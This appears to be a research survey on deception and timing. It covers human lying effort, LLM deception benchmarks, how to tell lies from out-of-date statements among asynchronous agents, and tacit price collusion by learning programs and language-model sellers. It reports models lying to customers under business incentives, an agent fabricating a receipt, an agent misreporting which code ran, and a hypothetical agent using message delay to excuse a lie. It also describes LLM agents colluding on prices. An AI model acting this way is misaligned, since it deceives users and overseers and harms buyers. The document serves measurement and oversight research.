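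Burgoon (2015) explains in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* that a liar who talks face to face has to invent content while also taking turns, watching the listener and controlling voice and expression. In a text chat, the liar has less to control and, if replies can wait, more time to compose them. Lying should therefore take the least effort in media that carry few cues and don't require an immediate answer.

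In one staged theft experiment, participants felt the least anxiety and mental load when they answered by text, and the most arousal face to face. However, they reported the most effort with an audio system that was new to them, so familiarity with the medium may also matter. In an earlier experiment by Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, liars found dialogue harder than monologue at first, but it became easier as they adapted to their partner's feedback and shared the work of keeping the conversation going.

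Burgoon lists thirteen conditions that affect whether lying is harder than telling the truth. Several are predictions that she invites others to test.

| Condition | Lying tends to be harder when | The gap narrows or reverses when |
|---|---|---|
| Memory demands | The liar must recall the truth, invent an alternative and compare the two | A stock phrase will do |
| Motivation | The liar badly wants to succeed | Truth-tellers are just as anxious to seem credible |
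| Incentives and consequences | A lot depends on the outcome | The lie is trivial and safe |
| Kind of talk | The liar must give an account that others can check | The question asks for an opinion |
| Form of deceit | The liar makes up a complex story | The liar leaves something out, or the truth is painful to tell |
| Expected length | Listeners expect a full account | One word is enough |
| Permission | An experimenter tells the person to lie | A skilled liar chooses to lie |
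| Medium | The conversation is live, with sound and picture | The liar writes and can delay the reply |
| Preparation | The liar has to improvise | The liar has planned or rehearsed |
| Age of the event | It happened recently | It happened long ago, and an honest person struggles to remember |
| Relationship | The questioner is hostile | A friendly listener suggests explanations |
| Familiarity | The listener knows the liar's history | The liar knows what the listener will believe |
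| Span | Many statements have to agree | The lie is a single short reply |

The rules of a test directly set several of these factors, including the expected length, the medium, the time to prepare and the number of statements over which a liar has to keep up the lie. On Burgoon's account, Huang and Xiao's broadcast games were an easy setting for a liar because players made one statement a day and faced no questions before the vote.

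The evidence on preparation is weaker than the theory suggests. Burgoon cites three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that found mixed results and small effects. Planned lies did have shorter delays and fewer silent pauses than unplanned ones, and people find them harder to detect. She also describes research in which time pressure had the opposite of its usual effect. When a lie was easy to make up and likely to benefit them, people sometimes lied faster than they told the truth. Forcing an immediate answer could therefore make lies both easier to detect and more common.

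### How much longer people take to lie

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that people took much longer to lie than to tell the truth. After a correction for unpublished results, the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, was 1.05 (interval 0.93 to 1.17), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

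These studies differ a lot from a conversation. Participants sat at a computer and pressed keys in response to words or questions, usually as fast as they could. Each gave at least 20 truthful and 20 deceptive responses. Suchotzki and colleagues excluded experiments that let people prepare a response during a delay.

In interviews, the difference almost disappears. Two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies found effects of 0.02 and 0.13, neither statistically significant. A third, by Sporer and Schwandt, found a small but reliable effect of 0.18, according to *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*. Suchotzki and colleagues think poor measurement explains the weak results, because researchers often used stopwatches, collected few answers and did not ask people to hurry. People in an ordinary conversation may also have enough time to do the extra work of lying without an obvious delay.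 Either way, a slow reply is weak evidence of a lie unless the format makes everyone answer immediately.

Even in the laboratory, the delay sometimes doesn't appear. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, 17 people answered questions about a theft by pressing a button, and their true and false answers took practically the same time (p = 0.97). Such a small experiment can't overturn the pooled result, but it shows how unreliable the delay can be in a single test. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, Suchotzki and colleagues found that these tests are also vulnerable to deliberate countermeasures, such as slowing down when telling the truth.

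Two further results complicate the idea that lies are slow because they take up mental resources. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) also found that lies took longer, but the gap was the same whether or not participants were prepared to deceive. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues) pooled 21 studies to test whether an extra mental task makes lies easier to distinguish from truths. Truth-telling was consistently faster, but there was no evidence that the extra task widened the gap.

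Timing can still matter in live conversation. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* found that players in a live interactive game were slower to lie than to tell the truth. Players who slowed down more when lying were easier to catch. Listeners seem to treat hesitation as a sign of lying, and good liars seem able to control how much they hesitate.

Large delays can appear in live text too. Dando, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Sorting Insiders From Co-Workers*, had 60 people spend a day in a simulated crime investigation and secretly paid a quarter of them to leak information. Afterwards, everyone answered the same typed questions on a computer. They could not skip a question or go back, and some questions came up twice.

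The insiders took 696 seconds on average and the others took 340. This gap is about three times the standard deviation of the insiders' times. The insiders also wrote far less in response to two open questions, and their answers matched the computer logs less well. They may have taken longer partly because they had more to account for, since they had carried out secret tasks on top of their normal work.

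Dando and colleagues did not include a group that could answer hours later. Their result therefore shows that liars can be slow in live text, but not how much of the difference would remain if people had time to prepare. The theft experiment that Burgoon describes compared text with speech, which differ in much more than the time people have to answer.

### Separating the medium from the timing

Speech is usually live and writing is often delayed, so comparing the two can't show whether the medium or the timing matters. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) separated these factors in one experiment in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*. They assigned 207 pairs of people to speak or write about a topic they disagreed on, such as legalising drugs. Within each medium, some pairs conversed freely for 12 minutes and others took turns with breaks. In each turn, one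 person had a minute to record or type a message and the partner then had a minute to hear or read it, before they swapped roles.

People who spoke felt more mutual understanding with their partner than people who wrote, by 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.13 to 0.53). They also felt less conflict, by 0.44 (0.19 to 0.68). The estimated effects of timing were much smaller, −0.09 for understanding (−0.47 to 0.28) and −0.15 for conflict (−0.40 to 0.10), and neither was statistically significant.

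The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect of timing. The experiment was even less able to show whether timing matters more in one medium than in the other. It could reliably detect only interactions of at least 1.25 standard deviations, about five times the size of the one it estimated for understanding.

Bevis and colleagues call the condition with breaks asynchronous, but it has little in common with the open chat of Eckhaus and colleagues. The partners had fixed turns and could not interrupt each other, which removed the pressure of interruption. But they gained little time to prepare, at least when they spoke, because each person's minute to talk began as soon as the minute for listening ended.

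The participants in the experiment gave their real opinions, so it did not study lying. A study of deception could combine its design with that of *Conversing with a devil's advocate* (Duran and Fusaroli, 2017), in which one partner in each of 46 pairs secretly argued against their own view in one of two conversations. All the deceivers had three minutes to prepare and talked face to face, so the results can't show the effect of either condition. Assigning deceivers to different media, turn rules and preparation times would separate the effects of these three factors.

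### Reasoning before a reply

Unlike a person, a model gains nothing from having ten seconds instead of one to reply unless it uses the time to generate more text. The delay before its reply depends on the hardware, how busy the servers are and the program around it. For example, the typing delay in Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games made the agent seem slower but gave it no extra chance to think.

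The reasoning that a model can write before its visible reply is a closer counterpart to a person's thinking time. Developers can limit this reasoning with a token budget or an effort setting. A model can use the reasoning to draft a claim, check it against the transcript and replace it with a better one. Without this step, the model can't go back to change the start of a lie when the end doesn't fit.

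In this reasoning, a model could do much of the mental work that Burgoon attributes to liars, such as recalling the truth, choosing between possible lies and looking for contradictions. Other parts of her account apply poorly to a model in a text game, because it has no face or voice to control and there is little reason to expect nerves to spoil its performance.

Reasoning before a reply also differs somewhat from preparation. A person can rehearse a story before an interview begins, but a model usually starts reasoning only after it has read the question. Strategy notes from earlier games and plans that werewolves make together at night are closer to rehearsal. Huang and Xiao's agents had extended thinking switched off, but some carried notes from dozens of games. Those agents were well prepared, even though they had little time to think about each statement. Reporting only the reasoning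 setting would leave out this preparation.

In Ellawela's Avalon games, saboteurs with more reasoning effort more often let early missions succeed. This is some evidence that reasoning changes how models deceive, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes them lie more. A saboteur can hide its role by supporting a mission, without saying anything false, so its lie rate could stay the same or fall while its deception improves.

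More reasoning could raise or lower the lie rate. A model with a larger reasoning budget might find a lie that fits everything it has said so far, or it might decide against lying because the lie would be easy to check. Honest players would also benefit, because they could compare each claim with the earlier record. If every player receives a larger budget, researchers can't tell from a change in the win rate whether the liars or the detectors gained more.

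Researchers could also test whether a model's lies take longer to prepare, as human lies can, by counting the reasoning tokens it writes before true and false statements. The human results suggest that this would require many statements of each kind from the same model under the same conditions. Easy lies might not take any extra tokens. For example, mafia members in Huang and Xiao's games had almost nothing to invent when they copied a claim to be a citizen from the players before them.

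Live speech limits how much reasoning an agent can do. Ray and colleagues tested three voice agents, the fastest of which responded in 0.90 seconds. With clear sound and no interruptions, the agents performed almost as well as text models that do not reason first, but much worse than GPT-5 with reasoning. A text-based test with a large reasoning budget may therefore overestimate how well a voice agent can plan a lie during a call.

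Yakushev and colleagues describe systems that think while they listen, so agents may not always have to wait for an accuser to finish speaking before they start preparing a defence. If the accuser stopped early and demanded an answer, an agent that thinks while it listens would have less time to prepare.

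## Telling a lie from an out-of-date statement

A true statement can mislead if an interruption cuts it short, and it can become false if it is delayed. In a conversation without turns, the facts may change after an agent writes a true report but before the listener receives it, so the report is false when it arrives. A judge who doesn't know what the agent had read when it wrote the report can easily mistake it for a lie.

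### Four events in two orders

Suppose three programming agents share some code. A tester checks it, an editor changes it, and a coordinator decides when to release it.

| Time | Event | Do the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tester reads the results | Yes |
| 10:01 | The tester writes "All tests pass" | Yes |
| 10:02 | The editor changes the code and breaks a test | No |
| 10:04 | The coordinator receives the tester's message | No |

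The tester didn't know about the editor's change when it reported success, so the statement shouldn't count toward its lie rate. But a transcript sorted by delivery time lists the change before the tester's message. A judge who reads it sees an agent claim success two minutes after a test began to fail, and would probably call the claim a lie.

Suppose the tester reads at 10:03 that a test has failed, but wants the release to go ahead and immediately sends "All tests pass". The coordinator's transcript looks the same as before. If the coordinator objects, the tester can say it ran the tests before the editor's change, and nothing in the transcript contradicts this. It could also prepare the excuse by leaving the editor's messages unread. A judge will accuse honest agents if it treats every false statement that arrives after a change as a lie, but will miss this tester's lie if it excuses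 them all. Both cases are hypothetical, and none of the experiments below tested whether agents use delay as an excuse.

The problem grows with the delay. If breaking changes occur at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that one comes within four minutes of the tester's reading is 1 − e^(−4/10), or about 33%. With a delay of four seconds, the chance is under 1%. A judge who relied on the order of delivery could give the same honest agent a lie rate of about 33% on a slow system and almost zero on a fast one.

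### How agents handle late and duplicate results

Late reports cause trouble even among agents that have no reason to deceive. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks, such as repairing code or negotiating a purchase. In each task, a main agent hands parts of the work to subagents that run on the same model. The main agent receives their results either one at a time while it keeps working (asynchronous delivery) or all together once every subagent has stopped (batched delivery).

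The nine agents completed 26.0% of tasks on average with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. Each agent did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. If delivery made no difference, all nine would do worse by chance in about one in 500 experiments.

Some agents stopped too soon, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents misunderstood late results. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held plans the task required, and the program shut the subagent down before it could deliver them.

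Zeng and colleagues also scored how well the main agent responded to one particular result in each task. Half of the score depended on the agent's steps, such as keeping valid work and repeating the necessary checks, and half on the outcome.

| Kind of result | Example | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The same completion message arrives twice | 8.6 |
| Failed subtask | A subagent turns down its part of a delivery order | 12.2 |
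| Partial, then complete | Separate columns arrive before the merged table | 21.3 |
| Late but authoritative | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary | 29.1 |
| Conflicting | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a fault | 31.2 |
| Out of date | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer deal | 40.2 |
| Wider scope | An audio file arrives after the agent has planned for a single slide | 57.5 |
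| Slow but important | A key diagnosis is late while computing capacity shrinks | 60.7 |

The rows are hard to compare because they use different tasks, and a run that ended before the result arrived scored zero. Duplicates would still distort a count of lies, because a report can be true when it first arrives and false when the system delivers it again. A program that counts deliveries would count the second one as a lie, even though the agent sent the message only once.

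One recorded run suggests a partial solution, which is for agents to report "all tests passed on version 12" instead of "all tests pass", since the second claim can go out of date. In that run, a subagent reported late that its security patch had passed the tests, and another subagent had rewritten the code's history in the meantime. The first subagent had named the versions it tested, so its report was still true, and the main agent went on to check the current code itself.

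Instructing three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

Some failures looked more like deception. One main agent couldn't find a receipt, so it generated an image of one with invented contents. Another listed the lines of code that could run and presented the list as a record of the lines that had run. These claims had never been true, so they weren't out-of-date statements. But Async-RBench didn't test whether the agents knew the claims were false.

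### Agents that act while they are still thinking

In the timeline, the tester finishes reading before it writes. Yakushev and colleagues build agents that read and write at the same time. Their program runs several processes of the same model in parallel. Each process writes to its own block of memory, and the developer decides which blocks it can see. In one example, a "thinker" works on a problem while a "writer" summarises its progress for the user. The writer can read the thinker's notes as they grow, but the thinker doesn't see the summary.

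Yakushev and colleagues warn that such an agent may do something wrong or harmful before slower reasoning or monitoring can intervene. For instance, the writer might tell a user that a payment is safe just before the thinker finds a problem with it.

In their experiments, answering early saved time but reduced accuracy. On 34 tasks of finding faults in a stream of system logs, a concurrent agent running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered after reading about 55% of the log on average and got 19 tasks right. An agent that read the whole log first got 21 right. In another test, the researchers gave agents an image with an error and replaced it with the correct one while the agents were reasoning. Accuracy fell when the correction came later, partly because some agents had already answered.

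It is also harder to say what a concurrent agent knows. The thinker may have found the problem and recorded it in a note that the writer hasn't yet read. A judge who treated the agent as a single speaker would then call the writer's statement a lie, even though the writer didn't have the information.

Agents can also report a result before they have it. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, two or three tasks at once, with tools that answered after a delay. Weaker models often continued a task before the result they needed had arrived, and sometimes made up values based on what they assumed the result would be. An agent that requests a file copy and immediately reports success is also guessing. If the copy finishes before the message arrives, the report is true by the time it is read, and nobody notices that it was a guess.

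### What fixed turns keep constant

Turn-based tests of deception avoid most of these problems because the facts don't change while an agent is writing. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a performer agent works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. It submits its work and a supervisor agent replies with feedback, for up to three rounds per task. About half of the tasks include an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000. Both agents see the event.

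After the last task, GPT-5 acts as an auditor, reading the whole transcript and marking each submission as deceptive or not. Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the share of deceptive submissions ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324. Pressure raised DeepSeek V3.1's rate from 20.7% at the lowest pressure level to 47.8% at the highest. When the auditor saw only the step right after each event, the rate it found was 7.1 percentage points lower on average across four models.

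These rates depend on an assumption about what the performer knew. The auditor's rules require a plausible intent to mislead for advantage, and Xu and colleagues treat false statements linked to the pressure as deliberate. In one run, Qwen3-235B cited a file as the source of a 33% figure that the file didn't contain. This could have been a lie, or the model could have made up the figure and taken it for fact. Human annotators mostly agreed with the auditor (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but nobody had tested what the performer knew.

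The same rules would work badly in an asynchronous test because they tell the auditor to look for facts that the agent states differently in different rounds without explaining the change. An honest tester that reports passing tests at ten o'clock and failing tests at noon would fit that description.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that take turns speaking. In one of its four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and only the seller knows the house's true features. In the simplest of its five measures, a judge model decides whether each of the seller's statements is deceptive. About 26% of turns were deceptive even when the prompt didn't ask for deception.

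Their own measure, belief misalignment, looks at the listener instead. A model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation, and the score is

(final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of the seller's statements

Suppose a house has five features and the buyer starts out undecided about each, with a belief of 0.5. The total distance from the truth is 2.5. If the seller falsely claims there is a garage and convinces the buyer, the distance rises to 3.0. If the seller then convinces the buyer of something true about the garden, the distance falls back to 2.5, so the score is zero even though the seller lied.

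Belief misalignment still matched people's ratings of 60 dialogues better than the other four measures, with a correlation of 0.79. Abdulhai and colleagues also used it to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive less, using reinforcement learning over whole conversations. On the house task, the trained model scored 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

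Both tests hold the facts constant during each reply. In LH-Deception, the files and the pressure event stay the same while the performer writes and the supervisor responds. In the dialogues, the house has the same features throughout, so a statement that is true when the seller writes it is still true when the buyer reads it.

Without this guarantee, an out-of-date statement would get the same belief misalignment score as a lie. If a seller truthfully writes that nobody has made an offer, and an offer arrives before the buyer reads the message, the buyer ends up with a false belief. The score would correctly reflect that false belief but would not show whether the seller was honest.

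### Checking that the agent knew the truth

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a check for ignorance. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a model plays a customer-service agent whose company would profit from refusing customers what it owes them. Before the conversation, the researchers give the same model the company's policy and the customer's record, and ask a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund, with no customer present and no business incentive. They score the conversation for lying only if the model answers correctly, and the judge must quote the false claim exactly.

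The models rarely lacked the relevant knowledge. The 16 with published results on this check recognised 89.2% to 100% of valid entitlements, and their rate of false claims was at most 2.1% in conversations without a conflicting incentive. When the prompt gave a business incentive but no instruction to lie, three models, including GPT-5.5, never lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in about 53% of the scored conversations. The average lying rate across all 18 models was about 24%, and it rose to about 69% when the prompt told them to lie.

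The check shows that the model knew about the refund, but not that it knew a fee or deadline it mentioned was invented. The researchers therefore made a second count, limited to lies in conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was entitled to. For the 15 models with saved transcripts, this lowered the rate under incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%.

KnownLieBench also relies on facts that don't change. The policy and the customer's entitlement are the same during the neutral question and the conversation, so asking once is enough. In the programming example, asking the tester at 10:00 would show that it knew the tests were passing then, but not what it knew at 10:03.

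An asynchronous test would need to record what each agent had read when it wrote each message. Zeng and colleagues' program already does part of this by logging when each result enters the main agent's input, since a finished result may first wait in a queue, as messages do in many deployed systems. A deception test would also have to log when the agent began writing, when the facts changed and when the message arrived. A test of a concurrent agent would need a separate record for each process.

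| What the agent had read when it wrote | Its statement | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old facts | True when written, false on arrival | Out of date |
| Only the old facts | Already false when written | Honest mistake |
| No result yet | A guess presented as fact | Unsupported claim |
| The new facts | False when written | Possible lie |

The last row is only a possible lie because a model can overlook something in its input. Researchers could copy the agent as it was when it began to write and ask the copy a neutral question, such as whether the tests pass now. The copy would need the same messages but not the incentive to deceive, or it might lie too. A correct answer would make it less likely that the original statement was an honest mistake. Asking a copy also wouldn't disturb the original conversation.

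A reading record can't settle every case. A tester that knows the editor is about to break the code could write "All tests pass" while it is still true, and under the table this would count as out of date. A tester might also send an honest report, learn of the change afterward, and decide not to correct the report. Its silence would not count as a false statement, although Agarwal and colleagues might class it as omission. To catch this, the log would have to continue after delivery and show when the tester learned of the change and whether it sent a correction.

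## Collusion when agents act or talk at different times

Late information affects collusion as well as honesty. Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement only if each notices when the other undercuts it and responds before the undercutting has become profitable. How well they can do this depends on when each can change its price and what it sees of the other's prices between changes.

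Researchers have tested the effect of timing most directly with simple learning programs, not language models. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), the programs acted as sellers and all changed their prices at the same time. Klein (2021) had two sellers take turns. In both designs, the programs learned to charge more than they would under competition, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to collude.

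### Two sellers with random clocks

Real sellers rarely keep to either schedule. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) therefore gives each of two simulated sellers its own random clock. When its clock ticks, a seller picks a new price, and its rival picks one at the same moment with probability q. The sellers update independently at q = 0 and always together at q = 1. At q = 0.5, half of the ticks update both prices, and two-thirds of each seller's updates coincide with one by its rival.

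In a real market, q could represent how reliably a seller's software detects a rival's price change and reacts at once. It could also reflect shared causes, such as a surge in demand that makes both sellers reprice, or a platform's schedule for price changes.

The sellers use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each possible price. After charging a price for a while, the program moves that price's entry towards the profit it earned plus a discounted estimate of later profit, and leaves the other entries unchanged. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

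Conjeaud and colleagues measure the result with a standard collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit of the two sellers − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when neither could gain by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what each earns when both charge the price that maximises their joint profit. The index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit.

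The simulated products cost 1 each to make. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses the same market and puts the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.223 per potential customer at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. For example, if both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and the index is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

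The price of 1.70 is halfway between the two benchmarks, but the profit index is well above one-half because most of the extra profit comes from the first part of the price rise. Bichler and colleagues report an index based on prices, which would be 0.50 here, so readers can't compare the two studies' figures directly.

### Why sellers without memory have to move together

In the simplest version, a seller has only its table, with no record of its rival's prices or its own earlier ones. Such sellers can't punish a rival, but they still end up charging high prices when they update at the same time.

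Conjeaud and colleagues ran this version 100 times for each combination of q and exploration rate. The sellers chose from 20 discrete prices, so a competitive outcome can have an index of up to 0.043. With fully independent clocks, the sellers' profits were about as low as under competition. At a given exploration rate, collusion increased with q.

To see why, suppose that each seller can charge only the monopoly price (high) or the competitive price (low). The demand formula gives these profits:

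| Seller's own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Suppose both sellers charge the high price. Eventually one of them tries the low price, finds that it earns more and keeps it. The other then does better with the low price too, so it also switches. Now both earn only 0.223, so the entry for the low price in each seller's table falls until it is below the entry for the high price. If the sellers update together, they tend to switch back to the high price at the same time, and both earn 0.337 again.

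With independent clocks, one seller switches back to the high price first. Its rival is still charging the low price, so the first seller earns 0.118, and its entry for the high price falls. By the time the rival tries the high price, the first seller has often gone back to the low one.

Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the timing partway through a run. Two sellers, each choosing between two prices, updated together 100,000 times and kept returning to high prices. After the researchers switched them to independent clocks, the sellers failed to return to high prices together and mostly charged low ones.

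The index can be high even when the sellers haven't learned to collude. When they explored very often, it went up again because they picked many prices at random, and many of the available prices are high. An experimenter who looked only at profits could mistake this random pricing for collusion.

### What a seller sees of its rival

Conjeaud and colleagues then gave the sellers some memory, in two versions with the same market and clocks. In both, a seller knows its own last price. In one version it also knows the average price its rival has charged since the seller's last update, and in the other it also knows the rival's current price.

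With the current price, the collusion index stayed very high even at q = 0. With the average price, it fell at low values of q to barely above the index of sellers that price at random, and collusion appeared only when most updates were simultaneous.

A seller that sees only a rival's average price can't easily learn to punish price cuts. Suppose the rival charges 1.90 for eight hours and then 1.50 for two. The average is 1.82, the same as if it had charged 1.82 throughout. From the average alone, the seller can't distinguish a deep cut that is still in force from a slightly lower price that has lasted all day, but it could if it saw the current price of 1.50.

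When both sellers always update together, the rival's price doesn't change between a seller's updates, so the average is the actual price. With independent clocks, the rival has a 50% chance of changing its price at least once between those updates.

To test for punishment directly, the researchers also forced one trained seller to cut its price and recorded both sellers' next 30 updates. In the typical collusive pattern, both prices fall and then return to the high level. A program then tried to separate these recordings from those of untrained sellers without using labels. It found clear patterns of punishment at every level of q with the current price, but hardly any at low q with the average price. The researchers ran only ten pairs of sellers for each value of q, so small differences between nearby values mean little.

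Researchers also dispute whether this pattern shows punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning sellers react the same way when a rival raises its price, and even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive price. The reaction might therefore be a general response to anything unusual. Profits fall at low q under either explanation.

Klein's alternating sellers fit these results. They never updated at the same time, but each responded to a price that its rival had already set and could not yet change. Updating at different times therefore doesn't prevent collusion by itself. It matters most when sellers are also poorly informed.

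Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could make collusion harder by adding random delays to price updates, or by giving pricing programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. They don't want to hide prices from shoppers, who benefit from comparing them.

### Fuel prices in Western Australia and Germany

Fuel markets in Western Australia and Germany offer a rough real-world comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day so that drivers can compare them. The Australian competition authority and academics have argued for years about the effect, but according to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes fuel prices but lets stations change them at different times. Montag and colleagues (2026) found that the German policy increased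 competition.

The contrast is consistent with the simulations, but it can't show that simultaneous updates caused the difference. The two markets have different owners, drivers and rules, and the Australian stations had to keep each price for a whole day. People set many of these prices, whereas the simulated sellers were programs that learned from a million updates.

German petrol stations update their prices separately, but Assad and colleagues (2024) still found that pricing algorithms raised their profit margins, though only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This fits the simulations if stations can see each other's current prices, because simulated sellers that saw the current price colluded even when they updated at independent times.

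### Language models as sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices simultaneously in each round. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but did not know the demand formula. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise its profit over a longer or shorter period.

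Two patient agents ended up charging 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged about the competitive price. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, and 7% above it when one of two agents had less access to past market data. Three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, but four charged only 11% more and five 3% more. The main patterns also appeared with GPT-5-mini.

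Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made little difference to the final price, which was 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to set the high price, and the smaller one followed it in later rounds. Agents can therefore develop an order of moves over time even when they act simultaneously in every round.

Keppo and colleagues base their predictions on a standard argument about patience and information. A seller that undercuts gains until its rival responds, and loses afterwards. Using the profits in the table of two prices, suppose that the rival keeps to the high price for k more rounds after the cut begins and then charges the low price for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Undercutting doesn't pay if

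δ^k ≥ (0.368 − 0.337)/(0.368 − 0.223), or about 0.21

The seller needs a δ of at least 0.21 to keep colluding if the rival responds after one round, and about 0.68 if the response takes four rounds. A slower response makes collusion harder to sustain, whether the rival is slow because it rarely gets to act or because it has poor information. This prediction assumes that sellers calculate their profits, and language models may not follow it.

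Bichler and colleagues tested some of these conditions with Gemini 3 Flash. In their main comparison, two agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same market as the Q-learning sellers. The researchers varied whether each agent saw its rival's price, and whether it got a full record of recent rounds or a summary for each price it had tried. The table shows their price-based index, averaged over five runs. On this index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

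| | Rival's price visible | Rival's price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Summary | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The average for a full record with hidden prices is uncertain because runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. But every run with a summary had a lower index than any run with a full record and visible prices.

Bichler and colleagues also varied how often the agents could revise their prices. When agents chose from a fixed list of prices, the index was 1.09 if they decided every round and 1.00 if they decided every 50 rounds. When they gave a probability for each price on the list, the figures were 1.07 and 1.04. From the calculation about patience, we would expect much less collusion among the slower agents, because a cheating rival can go unpunished for up to 50 rounds. But each figure for the slower agents is based on the last 100 rounds of a run, which contain only two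 decisions.

Both agents in a pair had the same update interval, so this tests the effect of how often sellers update, but not of whether they update together. Neither study varied q or anything like it. Keppo and colleagues mention different update frequencies as a feature of real markets, and Bichler and colleagues say their markets leave out asynchronous updates.

The Q-learning results may not apply to language models. The sellers without memory colluded because the entries in two tables crossed at the same moment, and a language model that reads a price history has no such table. It also learns differently. Bichler and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 decisions, and among agents with a full record, 94% of the written plans mentioned the rival's behaviour in some way. An agent that considers its rival's behaviour might work out that the rival updates at random times and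 allow for it.

The argument about information is more likely to carry over, because a seller has to notice undercutting before it can punish it. The lower prices with summaries, hidden prices or unequal data are all consistent with this. But an agent can also learn about its rival indirectly. In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only a summary. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the lowest price in the last 100 rounds averaged 0.356, just below the maximum of 0.36. When it couldn't, the average fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. The second agent had noticed from its own sales that it could keep selling at high prices. Each figure comes from a single run.

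A simultaneous pricing test could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much language models would collude in a market without rounds. Testing this directly would require having the same agents play with the same information at several values of q.

### Cartels that can talk

The sellers discussed so far exchanged no messages, so any collusion was tacit, like the mafia's coordination through votes in Huang and Xiao's silent games. When sellers can talk, collusion depends on whether they talk before or after they act, how often they talk, and whether they can write what they like.

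*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared experimental markets in which human sellers could or couldn't talk before setting prices. Talking raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and most of all in medium-sized markets. Sellers also continued to collude after the researchers switched off the chat. An early conversation can thus affect behaviour long after it ends, so removing a channel halfway through a test doesn't return the players to their original behaviour.

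Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, used a game in which players could sustain collusion if they expected each other to punish cheating. Credible threats of punishment, sent before play began, were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. But players who had to choose from a limited set of messages did not make credible threats, even though the set allowed them. A second chance to talk made collusion easier in this experiment, although some theories predict that it weakens collusion because players who can renegotiate may talk each other out of the punishment.

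A test that restricts agents to a menu of messages, or lets them talk only once, could therefore find less collusion than the same agents would achieve in an open chat. But these experiments used people, and language models may use a menu differently.

### Messages before and after the choice

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player chose action A or B. In half of the games, the players also communicated by simultaneous broadcast before acting in each round. Each player wrote one sentence to the other, and the program showed both sentences only once both were ready.

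Players switched action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. A player that chose at random each round would switch at most half the time, so the players without messages weren't choosing at random. Qwen 2.5 7B switched after every round in 91.5% of its games without messages, usually in step with its partner. Across 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five.

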